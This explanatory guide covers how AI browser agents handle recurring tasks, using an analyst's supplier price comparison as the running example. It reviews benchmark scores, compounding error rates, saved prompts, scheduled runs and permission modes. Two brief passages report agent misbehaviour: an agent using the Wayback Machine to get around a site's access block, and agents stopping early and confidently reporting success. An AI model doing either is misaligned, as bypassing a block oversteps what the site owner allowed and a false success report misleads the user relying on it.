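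The browser in the desktop app is probably the best choice for the quote form. It takes one extra login, which is little work, and gives the agent access to one account instead of ten. Her own Chrome makes more sense when a task needs several accounts at once, and the cloud browser is useful for long-running jobs, such as checking every hour whether an appointment has become free.

### How often agents succeed

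Agents now succeed at most short tasks. The original OSWorld tasks take a person about two minutes, roughly as long as the quote form. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists scores of 78.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 78.7% for GPT-5.5 and 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) scored the intermediate goals of such tasks rather than only the final result, and the newer Claude Opus 5 got 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on the original test.

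OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on longer jobs. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours and often involve several programs or sites. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It reads the company's guidelines, finds receipts in an inbox, matches them with bank charges and looks up an employee number in an old claim. A new email may change the task halfway through, and if the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user.

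Each task has about 27 checks on average. The full-completion score counts only tasks that pass every check, while the partial score also gives credit for tasks that pass some of them. A claim with the right amounts but the wrong employee number could get a high partial score, even though the accounts department might send it back.

| System | Full completion | Partial score | Source and conditions |
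|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | *OSWorld 2.0*, June 2026, all 108 tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | *OSWorld 2.0*, June 2026, all 108 tasks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | 65.7% | OpenAI, September 2026, simulated timing |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | OpenAI, September 2026, offline tasks only, simulated timing |
| Simular Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | Simular, a co-author of the benchmark |
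| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |

The companies measured the four later results themselves. OpenAI published the two partial scores for its own models, while Steel.dev, a company that tracks reported results, lists the figures for Sai and Fable and the conditions for Astra. The offline version has 82 of the 108 tasks, according to *RSIAgent* (2026). Yutori reported in September that the benchmark's official ranking had not changed since 25 June (*OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard*, 2026). The later scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones or with each other, but the improvement over a few months is large enough that much of it is probably real. Even so, Fable completed fewer than half the tasks on Anthropic's modified version of the benchmark.

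Longer tasks were much harder. In the June tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. For tasks of more than 163 minutes, every model in that comparison scored zero.

Odysseys is closer to everyday browser use. Jang and colleagues built its 200 tasks largely from people's real browsing histories and ran the agents on live websites, often across several tabs. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, met every requirement in 97.8% of the easy tasks, 71.7% of the medium ones and 11.0% of the hard ones. In one task, the agent had to find ten knee surgeons in New York, enter them in a spreadsheet and leave each surgeon's page open in its own tab. GPT-5.4 did this perfectly in 93 steps. But both models scored zero on tasks such as planning a trip to all thirty major-league baseball stadiums. They often got stuck collecting the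 schedules. Opus sometimes kept researching until it ran out of steps, leaving an empty document.

The gap between partial and full completion is widest in office work. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) gave agents 110 tasks that combined web research with making a Google document, spreadsheet or set of slides. Perplexity's Comet, running on Claude Opus 4.7, did best. It passed about 65% of the checks in an average task but fully completed only three tasks (2.7%), all of them documents. OpenAI's Atlas, since retired, fully completed none. One of Comet's slide decks passed 59% of its checks even though its messy layout made it unusable.

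The 2.7% figure probably understates how much of the work is usable. Gill and colleagues compared 100 of their automatic checks with an expert's judgement, and the two agreed in 82 cases. Each task has about 25 checks, and a single wrong rejection is enough to fail a finished document. The software around the model also made a large difference. The share of passed checks fell from 65% to 39% when the same Claude model ran in an open-source setup. A model's score in one product is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work in another.

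Newer models are better at finding figures in office files. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, according to company figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). This was not a browser test, but counting only the questions the model got right all five times is useful for anyone planning to repeat a task every week, because a model that is right four times out of five will eventually enter a wrong price.

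Benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they are. Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 runs that five older benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong. Sometimes the agent had solved the task in a way the checker didn't accept. In other cases the task was impossible, such as reading the battery level on a machine with no battery. Dong and colleagues didn't review runs marked as successes, and some of those verdicts may have been wrong too.

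Journalists' tests are closer to what an ordinary user would experience, but much smaller. TechRadar ran its webinar form test only once, and The Verge's tests from December 2025 predate the current models. In November 2025, Anthropic warned users that Claude might handle the same task differently each time if the instructions were ambiguous, and that it could be slower than doing the work by hand.

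### How errors add up

A high success rate for each step can still produce a poor success rate for the whole task. Suppose the agent needs 30 steps for the quote form, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and a failure in one step has no effect on the chance of failure in the others. The task succeeds only if all 30 steps do, so its chance of success is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times:

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

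About one form in four would contain an error. With 100 steps, the chance of a perfect run falls to 37%. To get all 30 steps right 95% of the time, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.8% per step.

Real agents don't follow this formula exactly, because they can notice and repair mistakes. If the agent in the example catches and corrects half its errors, only 0.5% of steps leave a lasting mistake, and the chance that the form is correct rises to 86%. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 482 tool calls per task. If each call had a 99% chance of being right and the agent repaired no errors, it would have completed fewer than 1% of the tasks, but it completed 20.6%. Its calls must have been more reliable than 99%, or it repaired some errors, or some errors didn't matter, and probably all three were true.

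Jang and colleagues saw agents recover from failures in inventive ways. GPT-5.4 sometimes found product details in the source code of a shop's page when the page failed to load properly. When a site blocked access, Opus 4.6 sometimes looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. An archived page may show an outdated price, and using it gets around a block that the site's owner may have intended.

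Agents spend little of their activity detecting and fixing their own mistakes, less than 7% for every model analyzed in OSWorld 2.0. Dong and colleagues traced 39% of genuine failures to agents missing or ignoring feedback, such as by repeating a click that did nothing or stopping too early, and 35% to bad planning. Only 14% came from wrong clicks and other problems in carrying out a sensible plan. A user who checks only whether the agent clicks in the right place would miss most of these failures.

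Errors also tend to come in groups. If an agent reads the date format correctly in 99 runs out of 100 and gets all 30 dates wrong in the other, it is still right about 99% of the dates, but 99% of its runs are perfect, rather than the 74% expected if the errors were independent. The one bad run is much worse, though, and harder to spot because its dates are all consistent with each other. Loops have a similar effect, since one mistake leads to many useless steps. *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) cites earlier research in which agents failed mainly because they got stuck in loops or lost track of the goal, rather than because they ran out of context.

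The user can make up for some of this by dividing the work. In its 2025 advice, Anthropic suggested stating the exact number of items, as in "Process all 47 emails", and having Claude ask for confirmation after every 20. If the analyst has thirty quote requests to send, she could check the first one carefully before the agent starts on the second. She would have a good chance of noticing that 3 April has become 4 March before the agent repeats the mistake in the other 29.

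## How saved prompts and recorded workflows work

Once the analyst has found a request that gives her a good comparison, she can save it and use it again next month. In Chrome and in Claude, a saved prompt consists of a name and the text of the instruction. Each time she runs it, the agent reads the tabs she is sharing, with the suppliers' current prices. It works in the accounts she is logged in to, with the permissions and model in use at the time. The answer can therefore change from one month to the next even if the saved prompt stays the same.

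Earlier conversations can also affect the result of a saved prompt. If a user reruns a price comparison in last month's chat, last month's prices are still in the context. In June 2026, OpenAI's agent could also use saved memories while working in Chrome if the user had turned that feature on, so a past remark about a supplier might affect a later comparison.

### Saving a prompt and running it again

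| | Skill in Chrome, June 2026 | Claude shortcut, September 2026 | ChatGPT skill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the product stores | A name and a prompt | A name and a prompt | Instructions, sometimes with examples and code |
| How it starts | The user types / and picks it | The user types / and picks it, or schedules it | The user asks for it, or ChatGPT applies it automatically |
| Where the user edits it | The Skills page in Chrome | The extension's settings | The Skills editor, or a chat |
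| Who can use it | Adults with Chrome set to US English | Subscribers on paid plans | Business, healthcare and education customers |

In Chrome, the user can write a Skill from scratch or save a prompt from the chat history as one. The advantage of saving a prompt is that she has already seen it work once. When she edits a Skill, she can click a pencil icon to make the instructions what Google calls "more robust". She should read the new text before saving it.

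A Skill is available on every desktop computer where the user is signed in to Chrome, but the user's open tabs do not carry over with it. Ismail said at the launch that a Skill still asks for confirmation before certain actions, such as sending an email or adding a calendar event, so saving a prompt does not approve those actions in advance.

Google has given conflicting information about whether Skills are available on work accounts. In May 2026, Google's *Turn your AI prompts into one-click tools using skills in Chrome* (2026) told administrators that Skills would be on by default for everyone with access to Gemini in Chrome, and that administrators would have no separate control over the feature. In June, Google's help page said that Skills were unavailable on managed accounts unless an administrator had enabled them. Employees can check whether they have Skills by typing a slash in Gemini's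 panel.

The word "skill" also has several meanings. The Gemini app has its own skills, which Tokuno (2026) announced on 30 September in *Let skills in Gemini tackle your most repetitive tasks* as the replacement for an older feature called Gems. Claude has both shortcuts and skills. A user's existing Cowork skills now also work in the browser, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*.

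OpenAI's June documentation for the Chrome extension described no saved prompts. The nearest equivalent is a ChatGPT skill, which OpenAI's *Using skills* (2026) recommends to people who keep pasting in the same prompt. A skill's main part is a plain text file that the user can read, edit and share. Unlike a saved prompt, an installed skill can be applied without the user asking for it, according to OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT*. What the user typed may therefore not fully explain the answer she got.

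### Recorded workflows and ordinary scripts

Users can record a procedure that is easier to show than to describe. In Claude's classic side panel, they click a record icon, perform the steps, stop the recording and save it as a shortcut. As of September 2026, recording did not work in the newer Cowork panel, so users had to switch back to the classic panel first.

OpenAI added a similar feature to Codex on 18 June 2026, according to the *ChatGPT Business* release notes. The feature runs on Macs and was not available at first in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland. According to OpenAI's *Record & Replay*, Codex watches the user's actions and the window contents, then drafts a skill. The draft covers when to use the procedure, what information it needs, which steps to follow and how to check the result. For each new run, the user supplies whatever has changed, such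 as a file or a date range.

The agent must infer the procedure from a single demonstration, which shows what the user did but not why. Suppose the analyst opens Calder's page first because its tab is on the left, and chooses the annual price because her company signs one-year contracts. The agent may write "start with Calder" into the procedure and leave out the rule about annual prices. OpenAI advises users to explain their goal before recording and to add any preferences the recording doesn't show afterwards. Reading the draft is the analyst's best chance to catch a wrong guess before it affects every later run.

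An ordinary script repeats fixed steps, such as opening a certain address, reading the third cell of the price table and copying the number into a spreadsheet. Vaughan (2026) recalls in *Record and Replay* that early tools for recording such steps repeated every click exactly and failed if a dialogue box moved by three pixels.

A script's fragility can make problems easier to notice. If a supplier removes the price table, a script that reads the table's third cell usually stops with an error message. An agent looks for the price elsewhere on the page and often finds it, which saves the analyst from repairing a script. But the agent may also find a different price and carry on. A script can make the same mistake if the supplier inserts a column, because the third cell may then contain the setup fee.

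### One supplier comparison, saved in two versions

Suppose the analyst is buying software that charges per user. Three invented suppliers show annual prices of $216 (Brightwell), $228 (Calder) and $240 (Northfield). She could save a loose prompt:

> Compare the prices in these tabs and tell me which supplier is cheapest.

Or she could save a tighter one:

> Find the price per user for a one-year subscription, paid annually, before tax. Use only the tabs I have shared, which should be the current price pages of Brightwell, Calder and Northfield. First list the title and address of every tab you used. If a page is missing or you find a different one, stop and tell me. For each supplier, give the price and copy the exact words around it. Mention any other prices on the page, but do not convert a monthly price into an annual one. If you cannot find the annual price, write "not found". Do not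 use prices from memory or from earlier in this chat.

On the day she tests them, both versions name Brightwell as the cheapest, or give her a table that makes it obvious. The loose prompt seems good enough, and it is easier to write.

**A supplier adds a monthly price.** Brightwell's page now shows "$21 per month" beside "$216 per year". With the loose prompt, a current model would probably notice that $21 and Calder's $228 cover different periods. But it might multiply $21 by twelve, get $252 and rank Brightwell last. The analyst would see a table of three annual prices, like last month's, with Calder as the cheapest. She would have little reason to suspect a mistake, because the arithmetic is correct.

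With the tighter prompt, she should see $216 next to the words "per year", and a note about the monthly price. If Brightwell has instead hidden the annual price behind a button, she may see "not found" and have to spend a minute opening the page herself, but she'll know something has changed.

**She selects the wrong tab.** Instead of Brightwell's price page, she shares last year's offer, which quotes $204. With the loose prompt, the agent lists three suppliers and three prices, and Brightwell wins with a price it no longer offers. The tighter prompt should make the agent stop, because the offer isn't a current price page. If the offer is undated, the agent may not notice that it's old, but the list at the top of the answer would still include a title such as "Brightwell renewal offer". The model writes that list itself, so she should compare it with the tabs marked in the browser.

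If the wrong tab is her inbox, the tighter prompt should again make the agent stop, but by then the model has already received the text of her emails.

**The company updates the model.** The three pages haven't changed, and Northfield's small print still offers new customers their first year for $210. The old model ignored this offer, but the new one uses it. With the loose prompt, the analyst suddenly sees Northfield listed as the cheapest supplier. The tighter prompt doesn't mention discounts either, so the new model may still report $210. But that prompt also requires the model to copy the words around the price, so the analyst would see "first year only" beside the number.

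A model update can also worsen the results of a longer prompt more than those of a simple one. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compares successive versions of six model families, using the same prompts to judge whether documents were relevant to a search. With a simple prompt, 2.3% of cases got worse between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash. A prompt that took the models through a fixed set of criteria led to much higher rates in nearly every family. The researchers suspect that a small change in one step can alter the whole judgement. Reading a price is a different task, so the 2.3% is a poor guide to the analyst's prompt, but the difference between the two prompts is a good reason to leave out instructions that serve no purpose.

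An update can improve a model on average but make it worse at a particular task. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for warning signs of this, such as low confidence in the new model's answers, and found none that worked across all the tests. A better check is for the analyst to keep copies of three old price pages with the correct answers and rerun her prompt on them when the model changes.

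### Prompts that someone else wrote

Google launched Chrome's Skills with a library of more than 50 ready-made prompts, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Users can hover over a prompt to see what it does, or add it to their own Skills and edit it. Because Google wrote these prompts, they are unlikely to contain a hidden trick. They are more likely to fit a user's task poorly, since a general prompt for comparing products doesn't include the analyst's rule about annual prices.

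Even when a user asks for a saved prompt herself, it may contain text she has never read. In *Google just replaced Gemini Gems with Skills*, Pathak (2026) describes asking the Gemini app to create a skill for proofreading articles. Gemini saved more detailed instructions than he had given it. The extra instructions are mostly a convenience for proofreading, but the user should know what they are if the skill sends emails.

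A shortcut that Anthropic suggested in November 2025 shows why it is useful to read a prompt before running it. With this shortcut, Claude cleans up an inbox by archiving emails from certain senders, starring those that mention deadlines and deleting "obvious spam". Claude then reports what it archived and what needs attention, but the prompt doesn't include an instruction to list what it deleted. A user who reads the prompt first can add that in a few words.

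OpenAI lets workplace administrators give some members permission to install skills for others, so that ChatGPT uses them automatically. An employee could then get answers shaped by instructions she has not read or knowingly started. ChatGPT scans uploaded skills and may block them or mark them for review, but OpenAI warns that the scan does not replace the organisation's own check. In Gemini Enterprise, a separate product for companies, administrators can require approval before employees share skills, according to Google Cloud's *Manage skills*.

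Automatic checks on an agent's actions may not help much with a bad prompt. Anthropic's check compares important actions with what the user originally asked for. If the analyst runs a colleague's prompt without reading it, and it includes "send the comparison to all three suppliers", then sending the comparison matches her request. The check might still flag the action for some other reason, but it can't detect that she never saw that line.

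Shared prompts also need someone to maintain them. Google Cloud requires each skill in its own collection to have an owner, who updates it when a product changes or test results get worse. Most teams have nothing so formal, but OpenAI's administrators can see who owns each skill, how often people have used it in the past 30 days and when it was last updated. A popular price comparison that nobody has updated for a year would be a good one to check first.

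### How much results vary between runs

Results can vary even when the prompt, the pages and the model stay the same, because models usually choose their words and actions partly at random. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes consistency in the outcome, in the path the agent takes and in the time or money it uses. Variation in the path may not matter to an analyst who only wants the right price, but it matters more to an auditor, who has to follow a different series of steps each time.

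On short tasks, a leading model can be very consistent. For *cua-speedrun* (2026), researchers had GPT-6 Astra attempt the same 50 OSWorld tasks five times. It fully solved 42 of them every time, two of them four times and six of them never. These figures also show how much a user can learn from one successful test. The 218 successful runs can each be paired with the four other runs of the same task, which gives 872 pairs. In 864 of these, the other run succeeded too:

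(42 × 5 × 4 + 2 × 4 × 3) / (218 × 4) = 864 / 872 ≈ 99%

Once Astra had solved one of these tasks, another attempt was almost certain to succeed. In a second setup with faster input and output, the same calculation puts that chance at about 98%. But Astra never solved six of the tasks, which shows that an agent can also be consistently wrong. If the analyst doesn't check the first result, five identical tables could all contain the same wrong prices.

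A model can get nearly the same overall score on two runs while passing different tasks. In *ComponentBench* (2026), four smaller models each made two attempts at 278 tasks involving interface elements, and no model's total pass rate varied by more than 1.4%. Of the tasks that GPT-5 mini passed at least once using a set of browser tools, it passed about 91% both times. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figure was about 97%. Someone who has saved a prompt for one task therefore can't tell from a steady overall score whether that task will succeed every time.

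In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran OSWorld tasks repeatedly and traced unreliable results to both ambiguous instructions and differences in how the agents approached the work. They recommend letting agents ask about unclear points. That works when the analyst is at her desk, and she can then add her answer to the saved prompt so the agent doesn't have to ask again.

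These tests repeat a task from the same starting point, but real websites change. *TimeWarp* (2026) tests agents on versions of websites from different periods. The average number of buttons, links and other interactive elements on a page in its shop ranged from 4.4 to 34.7 across versions. Its encyclopaedia changed much less. The encyclopaedia's versions date from 2001 to 2025, so few users will see changes this large between monthly runs, but a single redesign can still alter much of what the agent receives.

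*StressWeb* (2026) tested agents on deliberately altered web pages. On the unaltered sites, 58% of runs included the same action twice in a row, and some alterations raised this to almost 97%. Repeating a click is often harmless, but on an "Add to order" button it could double the quantity. The researchers also warn that agents may stop early and confidently report success. Users may be especially likely to believe such a report from a saved prompt that has worked many times before.

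### Testing a shortcut, then loosening the permissions

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Simplify your browsing experience with Claude for Chrome* recommended supervising Claude closely while developing a shortcut. The user starts in a mode where Claude asks before acting, watches each step and improves the prompt until Claude can reliably finish the whole task. The user then saves the prompt as a shortcut, and can switch to a mode where Claude acts without asking or give Claude permission for the whole website.

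There is a good case for supervising a saved workflow less closely once it has been tested. Close supervision is most useful while the instructions still have gaps, and the results for Astra suggest that a short task that has worked once will usually work again under the same conditions. If the analyst had to approve every click of a comparison she has already tested twenty times, it would take up her time and probably teach her to approve without looking.

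But the test covers only the pages, accounts and model she used at the time. If all three suppliers each listed a single annual price that day, even twenty successful runs wouldn't show how Claude handles a monthly price. She could learn more from three or four runs on deliberately awkward pages, such as one with two prices, one with no price and one from the wrong supplier.

The looser permissions also apply beyond the shortcut she tested. Permission for a whole website covers other tasks on that site, including ones she has never tried. As of September 2026, Anthropic's new side panel kept the user's chosen mode for future sessions. If she switches to a looser mode for her price comparison on Monday, Claude will handle a new, untested request on Tuesday in the same mode.

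How far she should loosen the permissions depends on what the shortcut does. If it only reads three public price pages, a mistake ends up in a table that she can check against the quoted words before she buys anything. If it also sends quote requests through the suppliers' portals, she would do better to let Claude fill in the forms without interruption and then submit them herself.

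## How scheduled and event-triggered runs work

A scheduled run starts at a set time, as the analyst's supplier comparison does every Monday at eight. She could also set up an event-triggered run, which starts when something happens, such as a supplier's email arriving. Either way, the agent works while she is doing something else.

### What starts a run

In Claude in Chrome, the user clicks a clock icon in the panel and schedules a saved shortcut to run daily, weekly, monthly or annually. The "alarms" permission lets the extension start the shortcut at the chosen time, as Anthropic explained in November 2026.

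According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, in late November 2026 a ChatGPT task could run once, repeat on a schedule, respond to an event or watch for changes. Recurring tasks run at most once an hour on paid plans and once a day on the free plan.

An event-triggered task in ChatGPT has a trigger, a condition and a prompt. The analyst could choose a new Gmail message as the trigger, a supplier's address as the condition, and "draft a reply" as the prompt. Other triggers include new messages in a Slack channel and activity on GitHub. She must create a task as well as connect Gmail before a new message can start a run.

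A monitoring task checks repeatedly and notifies the user when it finds a relevant change. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT checks Gmail every hour for news that a package has arrived, so the user may find out up to an hour late.

Google's agent has similar options. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* (July 2026), which uses the agent's earlier name, describes time-based schedules, Gmail monitors that respond to certain emails, and topic monitors that follow subjects such as finance or local events. Google warns that monitors are a poor choice for urgent jobs, such as buying tickets the moment they go on sale.

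The analyst knows how often the agent will run on a time-based schedule, but with an email trigger, that depends on other people. If the condition names three suppliers' addresses, few strangers can start a run, but a condition such as "any email about prices" lets almost anyone start one. If the task also sends replies, a supplier's automatic holiday message could trigger a reply, which triggers another holiday message. OpenAI limits all of a user's event-triggered tasks to a combined 30 runs an hour and 720 a day. That would slow such a loop, but the supplier could still receive 30 emails an hour.

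### Where it runs and what it can reach

| | Where it runs | Accounts it can use | What has to stay on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome shortcut, November 2026 | The user's own Chrome | Sites where the user is signed in | The computer and Chrome |
| Claude Cowork task, November 2026 | The cloud | Connected apps | Nothing, unless the task needs local files or apps |
| ChatGPT scheduled task, 2026 | The cloud or the user's computer | Connected apps, and sites where the user has signed in through the cloud browser | Nothing, unless the task needs local files or skills |
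| Gemini Spark schedule, July and August 2026 | The cloud, with the user's Chrome or a remote browser | Connected apps, and sites signed in to in whichever browser it uses | Nothing, but the computer and Chrome for the user's own logins |

A Claude in Chrome shortcut can use the supplier portals where the analyst is already logged in, but only while Chrome is open. If she shuts her laptop on Friday and opens it at nine on Monday, the extension can't start a scheduled run at eight. Anthropic's help page doesn't explain which tabs a scheduled shortcut starts with, so she should put the price pages' addresses in the prompt.

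Cowork tasks can run while the user's laptop is asleep, according to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*. They use files saved to the user's Claude account and connectors, which link Claude to services such as Slack and Google Drive. But if Cowork needs to control the user's Chrome, the Claude desktop app has to be open and connected. Tasks created on individual plans before 6 October 2026 that ran on the user's computer still run there, so some users may have two similar tasks that behave differently when the laptop is shut.

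ChatGPT's scheduled tasks can use the browser as well as connected apps, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser*. The cloud browser cannot see the tabs on the user's laptop, so a prompt that says "use only the tabs I have shared" gives it nothing to read. For tasks that need local files, OpenAI tells users to keep the computer on and the desktop app running. Its help page on scheduled tasks does not mention the Chrome extension, so anyone who wants a scheduled run in their own Chrome should test it first.

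Gemini Spark can work in the user's Chrome while the computer is awake, and may use a remote browser if it isn't, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* (August 2026). In the remote browser, the task stops when a website asks for a login. A reviewer's claim in TechRadar's *I tried Gemini Spark in Chrome and it's the perfect AI* that Spark carries on even if the user closes the browser is therefore only partly true.

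This switch could also change the result without stopping the run. Suppose a supplier's portal shows negotiated prices to logged-in customers and list prices to everyone else. The agent reads the negotiated price when the laptop is open, but may report the list price from the same page when the laptop is shut.

### Expired logins and pending approvals

Websites log people out after a while, which can stop an unattended run. When this happens, ChatGPT's cloud browser pauses and asks the user to sign in. Google saves logins in Gemini's remote browser but may delete them automatically to protect the user's privacy, and the user then has to sign in again. Anthropic's help page does not cover expired logins in scheduled shortcuts. Getting the login from 1Password would not help a user who is away from her computer, because she has to approve each request herself.

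In ChatGPT, sending a message or changing data in another service may need the user's approval, and the task also pauses until she reviews the action. OpenAI tells users to check the Scheduled page if a task stops responding, but does not say whether ChatGPT notifies them when a task pauses for approval.

Google says Spark asks for confirmation before every task that involves web browsing. Google doesn't explain in its help pages whether a weekly task needs confirmation every week or only the first time. If Spark asks every week, the analyst's eight o'clock comparison won't start until she confirms it at nine.

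Claude's approval mode affects when it stops to ask the user. In automatic approval, if the safety check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish or pauses and asks the user. After repeated blocks, it asks about every step, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. Deleting emails needs explicit permission in every mode. The guide does not discuss scheduled runs, but a nightly inbox cleanup would presumably archive newsletters and then wait for permission before the first deletion.

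To reduce these pauses in Claude Code, its tool for programmers, Anthropic suggests running a new scheduled task once by hand and choosing "always allow" at each permission prompt. Later runs then skip most of the prompts, and the user can review or revoke the saved approvals. This makes sense for a task that reads a folder of price lists, but it is riskier for one that sends messages, because the user approves later messages before they are written.

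If the user clicks Stop in Chrome's side panel, Gemini stops browsing there but may continue in the remote browser or with another tool. To cancel the whole task, the user has to click Stop in Spark's text box. Google warns that a user who is offline may be unable to stop an unintended action in a scheduled run, and advises against scheduling sensitive tasks.

### Reading the result

ChatGPT can notify the user by push message, email or both, and the Scheduled page lists each task's results. Claude in Chrome can show a notification on the computer when it finishes or needs help. In Claude Cowork, every run has its own session that the user can open afterwards.

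Codex puts runs with findings in a section called "Triage", according to OpenAI's *Automations*. That saves the user from opening many empty reports, but the agent decides which runs have findings.

When the analyst watched the agent work, she could see it open last year's offer instead of the current price page. After a scheduled run, she has to work out from the finished table whether the agent used the right page. The quotes and page addresses she asked for in her saved prompt become more useful, because they may be the only signs of a mistake she sees when she is busy.

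A monitoring task gives her even less to read. 9to5Mac reported in June 2026 that ChatGPT's monitoring tasks notify users only when there is something worth reporting. If she hears nothing for three weeks, the prices may not have changed, the task may have paused, or the agent may have missed a change. She can schedule a short weekly message that lists the pages checked and the latest price on each, which would help her tell these cases apart. If the message doesn't arrive, she knows to check the task.

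### Missed runs, pauses and deletion

The help pages cover these points unevenly. In the table, "not explained" means the company's main help page for the feature does not settle the point.

| | After a missed run | Pausing | Expiry | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome shortcut | Not explained | Not explained | Not explained | The user can delete the shortcut, but the effect on its schedule is not explained |
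| Claude Cowork task | Not explained | By the user | Not explained | The user can delete the task, but the effect on past sessions is not explained |
| ChatGPT scheduled task | Not explained | By the user, or automatically in some cases | The user can set an end | Deleting the task leaves its chat |
| Gemini Spark schedule | Not explained | By the user, or when Spark is off or the subscription ends | No expiry date explained | Deleting the task thread deletes its schedules |
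| Claude Code task on the user's computer | One catch-up run | By the user | One-time tasks turn themselves off | Past sessions and the instruction file remain |

Anthropic explains missed runs most fully for Claude Code. If the computer is asleep at the scheduled time, the app skips the run. When the computer wakes, the app checks the past seven days for missed runs and starts a single catch-up run for the most recent one, so a daily task that missed six days runs once.

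One catch-up run is enough for a price comparison, since the analyst wants today's prices. But if a task saves a copy of the price page every day, a catch-up run can't recover the copies from the days it missed. Anthropic also notes that a task scheduled for 9 a.m. may run at 11 p.m., and suggests telling Claude in the prompt what to do if it starts late. The task's history lists each skipped run and the reason for it.

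Google says Spark may skip a run if, for example, the user has reached a usage limit or already has 15 tasks running. It doesn't say whether Spark makes up the run later. Schedules keep the time zone in which the user created them. If the analyst sets up her Monday run in New York and then travels to Los Angeles, it will start at five in the morning local time.

ChatGPT may pause an inactive task, but OpenAI doesn't say after how many days. To remove a task, a user has to delete the task itself, because deleting its chat only pauses it. If she has shared the task with a colleague, she also has to ask the colleague to delete their copy, because deleting the shared link prevents new copies but leaves existing ones running.

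Turning off Gemini Spark pauses its schedules, and turning it back on resumes them automatically. A user who turned Spark off because a schedule was causing problems may want to check the Schedules page right after turning it back on.

### Consent given once

When the analyst starts each comparison herself, she can look at the open pages and decide whether to go ahead. If she schedules it for every Monday for a year, she approves 52 runs in advance, although the pages, her access rights and the model can all change in that time.

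She also remains responsible for what the agent does. Anthropic tells users that they are responsible for everything Claude does in the browser on their behalf, including messages it sends. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* similarly makes users responsible for mistakes and unexpected results such as purchases. She might prevent some of these by watching the run, but scheduled runs are meant to work without her watching.

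A scheduled task can appear without the user setting it up. When someone connects a financial account to ChatGPT Finances, ChatGPT may create a task called "Weekly finances update", which the user can pause or delete. A summary of the user's own spending is fairly harmless, but because tasks can appear this way, it's worth checking the task list from time to time.

OpenAI recommends that users check the app and account, the event, any conditions and the instructions before relying on an event-triggered task. For Codex, it recommends automations that are specific, repeatable and easy to review. A task that produces one short table is easier to review than one that edits twelve documents, even if the agent is equally reliable at both.

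### What a small failure rate adds up to

Suppose a task runs every working day for 13 weeks, which makes 65 runs. Assume that each run has a 1% chance of going wrong, and that one bad run doesn't make another more likely. As with the steps of the quote form, the chance that every run is right is 0.99⁶⁵, so the chance of at least one bad run is:

1 − 0.99⁶⁵ ≈ 48%

A task that works 99 times out of 100 has nearly a 50% chance of failing at least once in a quarter. If it failed once in 1,000 runs, the chance would be about 6%. These failure rates are assumptions, and the analyst won't know the real rate for her task until she has checked many runs.

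The number of runs matters as much as the failure rate. An hourly task reaches 65 runs on its third day, as does a task that responds to every supplier email if 25 arrive daily.

Suppose the analyst checks every fifth run, or 13 of the 65. If bad runs are isolated, she will miss four out of five. The chance of at least one bad run among the 65 is 48%, but the chance that at least one of her checks falls on a bad run is about 12%. Thirteen clean checks would be encouraging, but they wouldn't rule out a wrong table among the other 52 runs.

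Failures often come in groups instead. A supplier moves the annual price behind a button, for example, and from then on the agent reports the monthly price. Suppose every run after the change is wrong, and the analyst notices as soon as she checks one. If the page changes just after a check, five runs will be wrong by the time of the next check, including the one she checks. If it changes just before the next check, only one will be wrong. Assuming the change is equally likely to come before any of the five runs, the average is:

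(5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) / 5 = 3

If she checked every tenth run, the average would be 5.5. Checking every run would reduce it only to one, because she checks after the agent has finished.

If a task only reads pages and makes a table, three wrong runs usually leave three tables to correct. This is a minor problem if the analyst keeps them to herself until she needs to buy something. It's more serious if a colleague places orders from the table every morning, because the agent's mistake then leads to a purchase.

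If the task emails all three suppliers on every run, three bad runs mean nine wrong emails. If the analyst discovers the problem on the third day, the suppliers have already read the first six emails and probably the last three. She can correct the prompt for tomorrow, but she still has to write to the suppliers about the wrong emails. A task that changes records can be harder to repair, since later runs may build on the wrong values.

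### Remedies and their costs

Some users will want to check every run, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what a mistake costs. If a check takes two minutes, 65 checks take 130 minutes. With a 1% failure rate, the task produces an average of 0.65 bad runs in that time. Even if her checks catch every mistake, a bad run would have to cost more than 200 minutes of work for them to save time overall:

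130 / 0.65 = 200 minutes

Correcting a private table might take ten minutes, so checking all 65 would be a poor use of her time. A wrong order for 5,000 licences could easily take more than 200 minutes to sort out and would also cost money, so she should review each order before the agent sends it.

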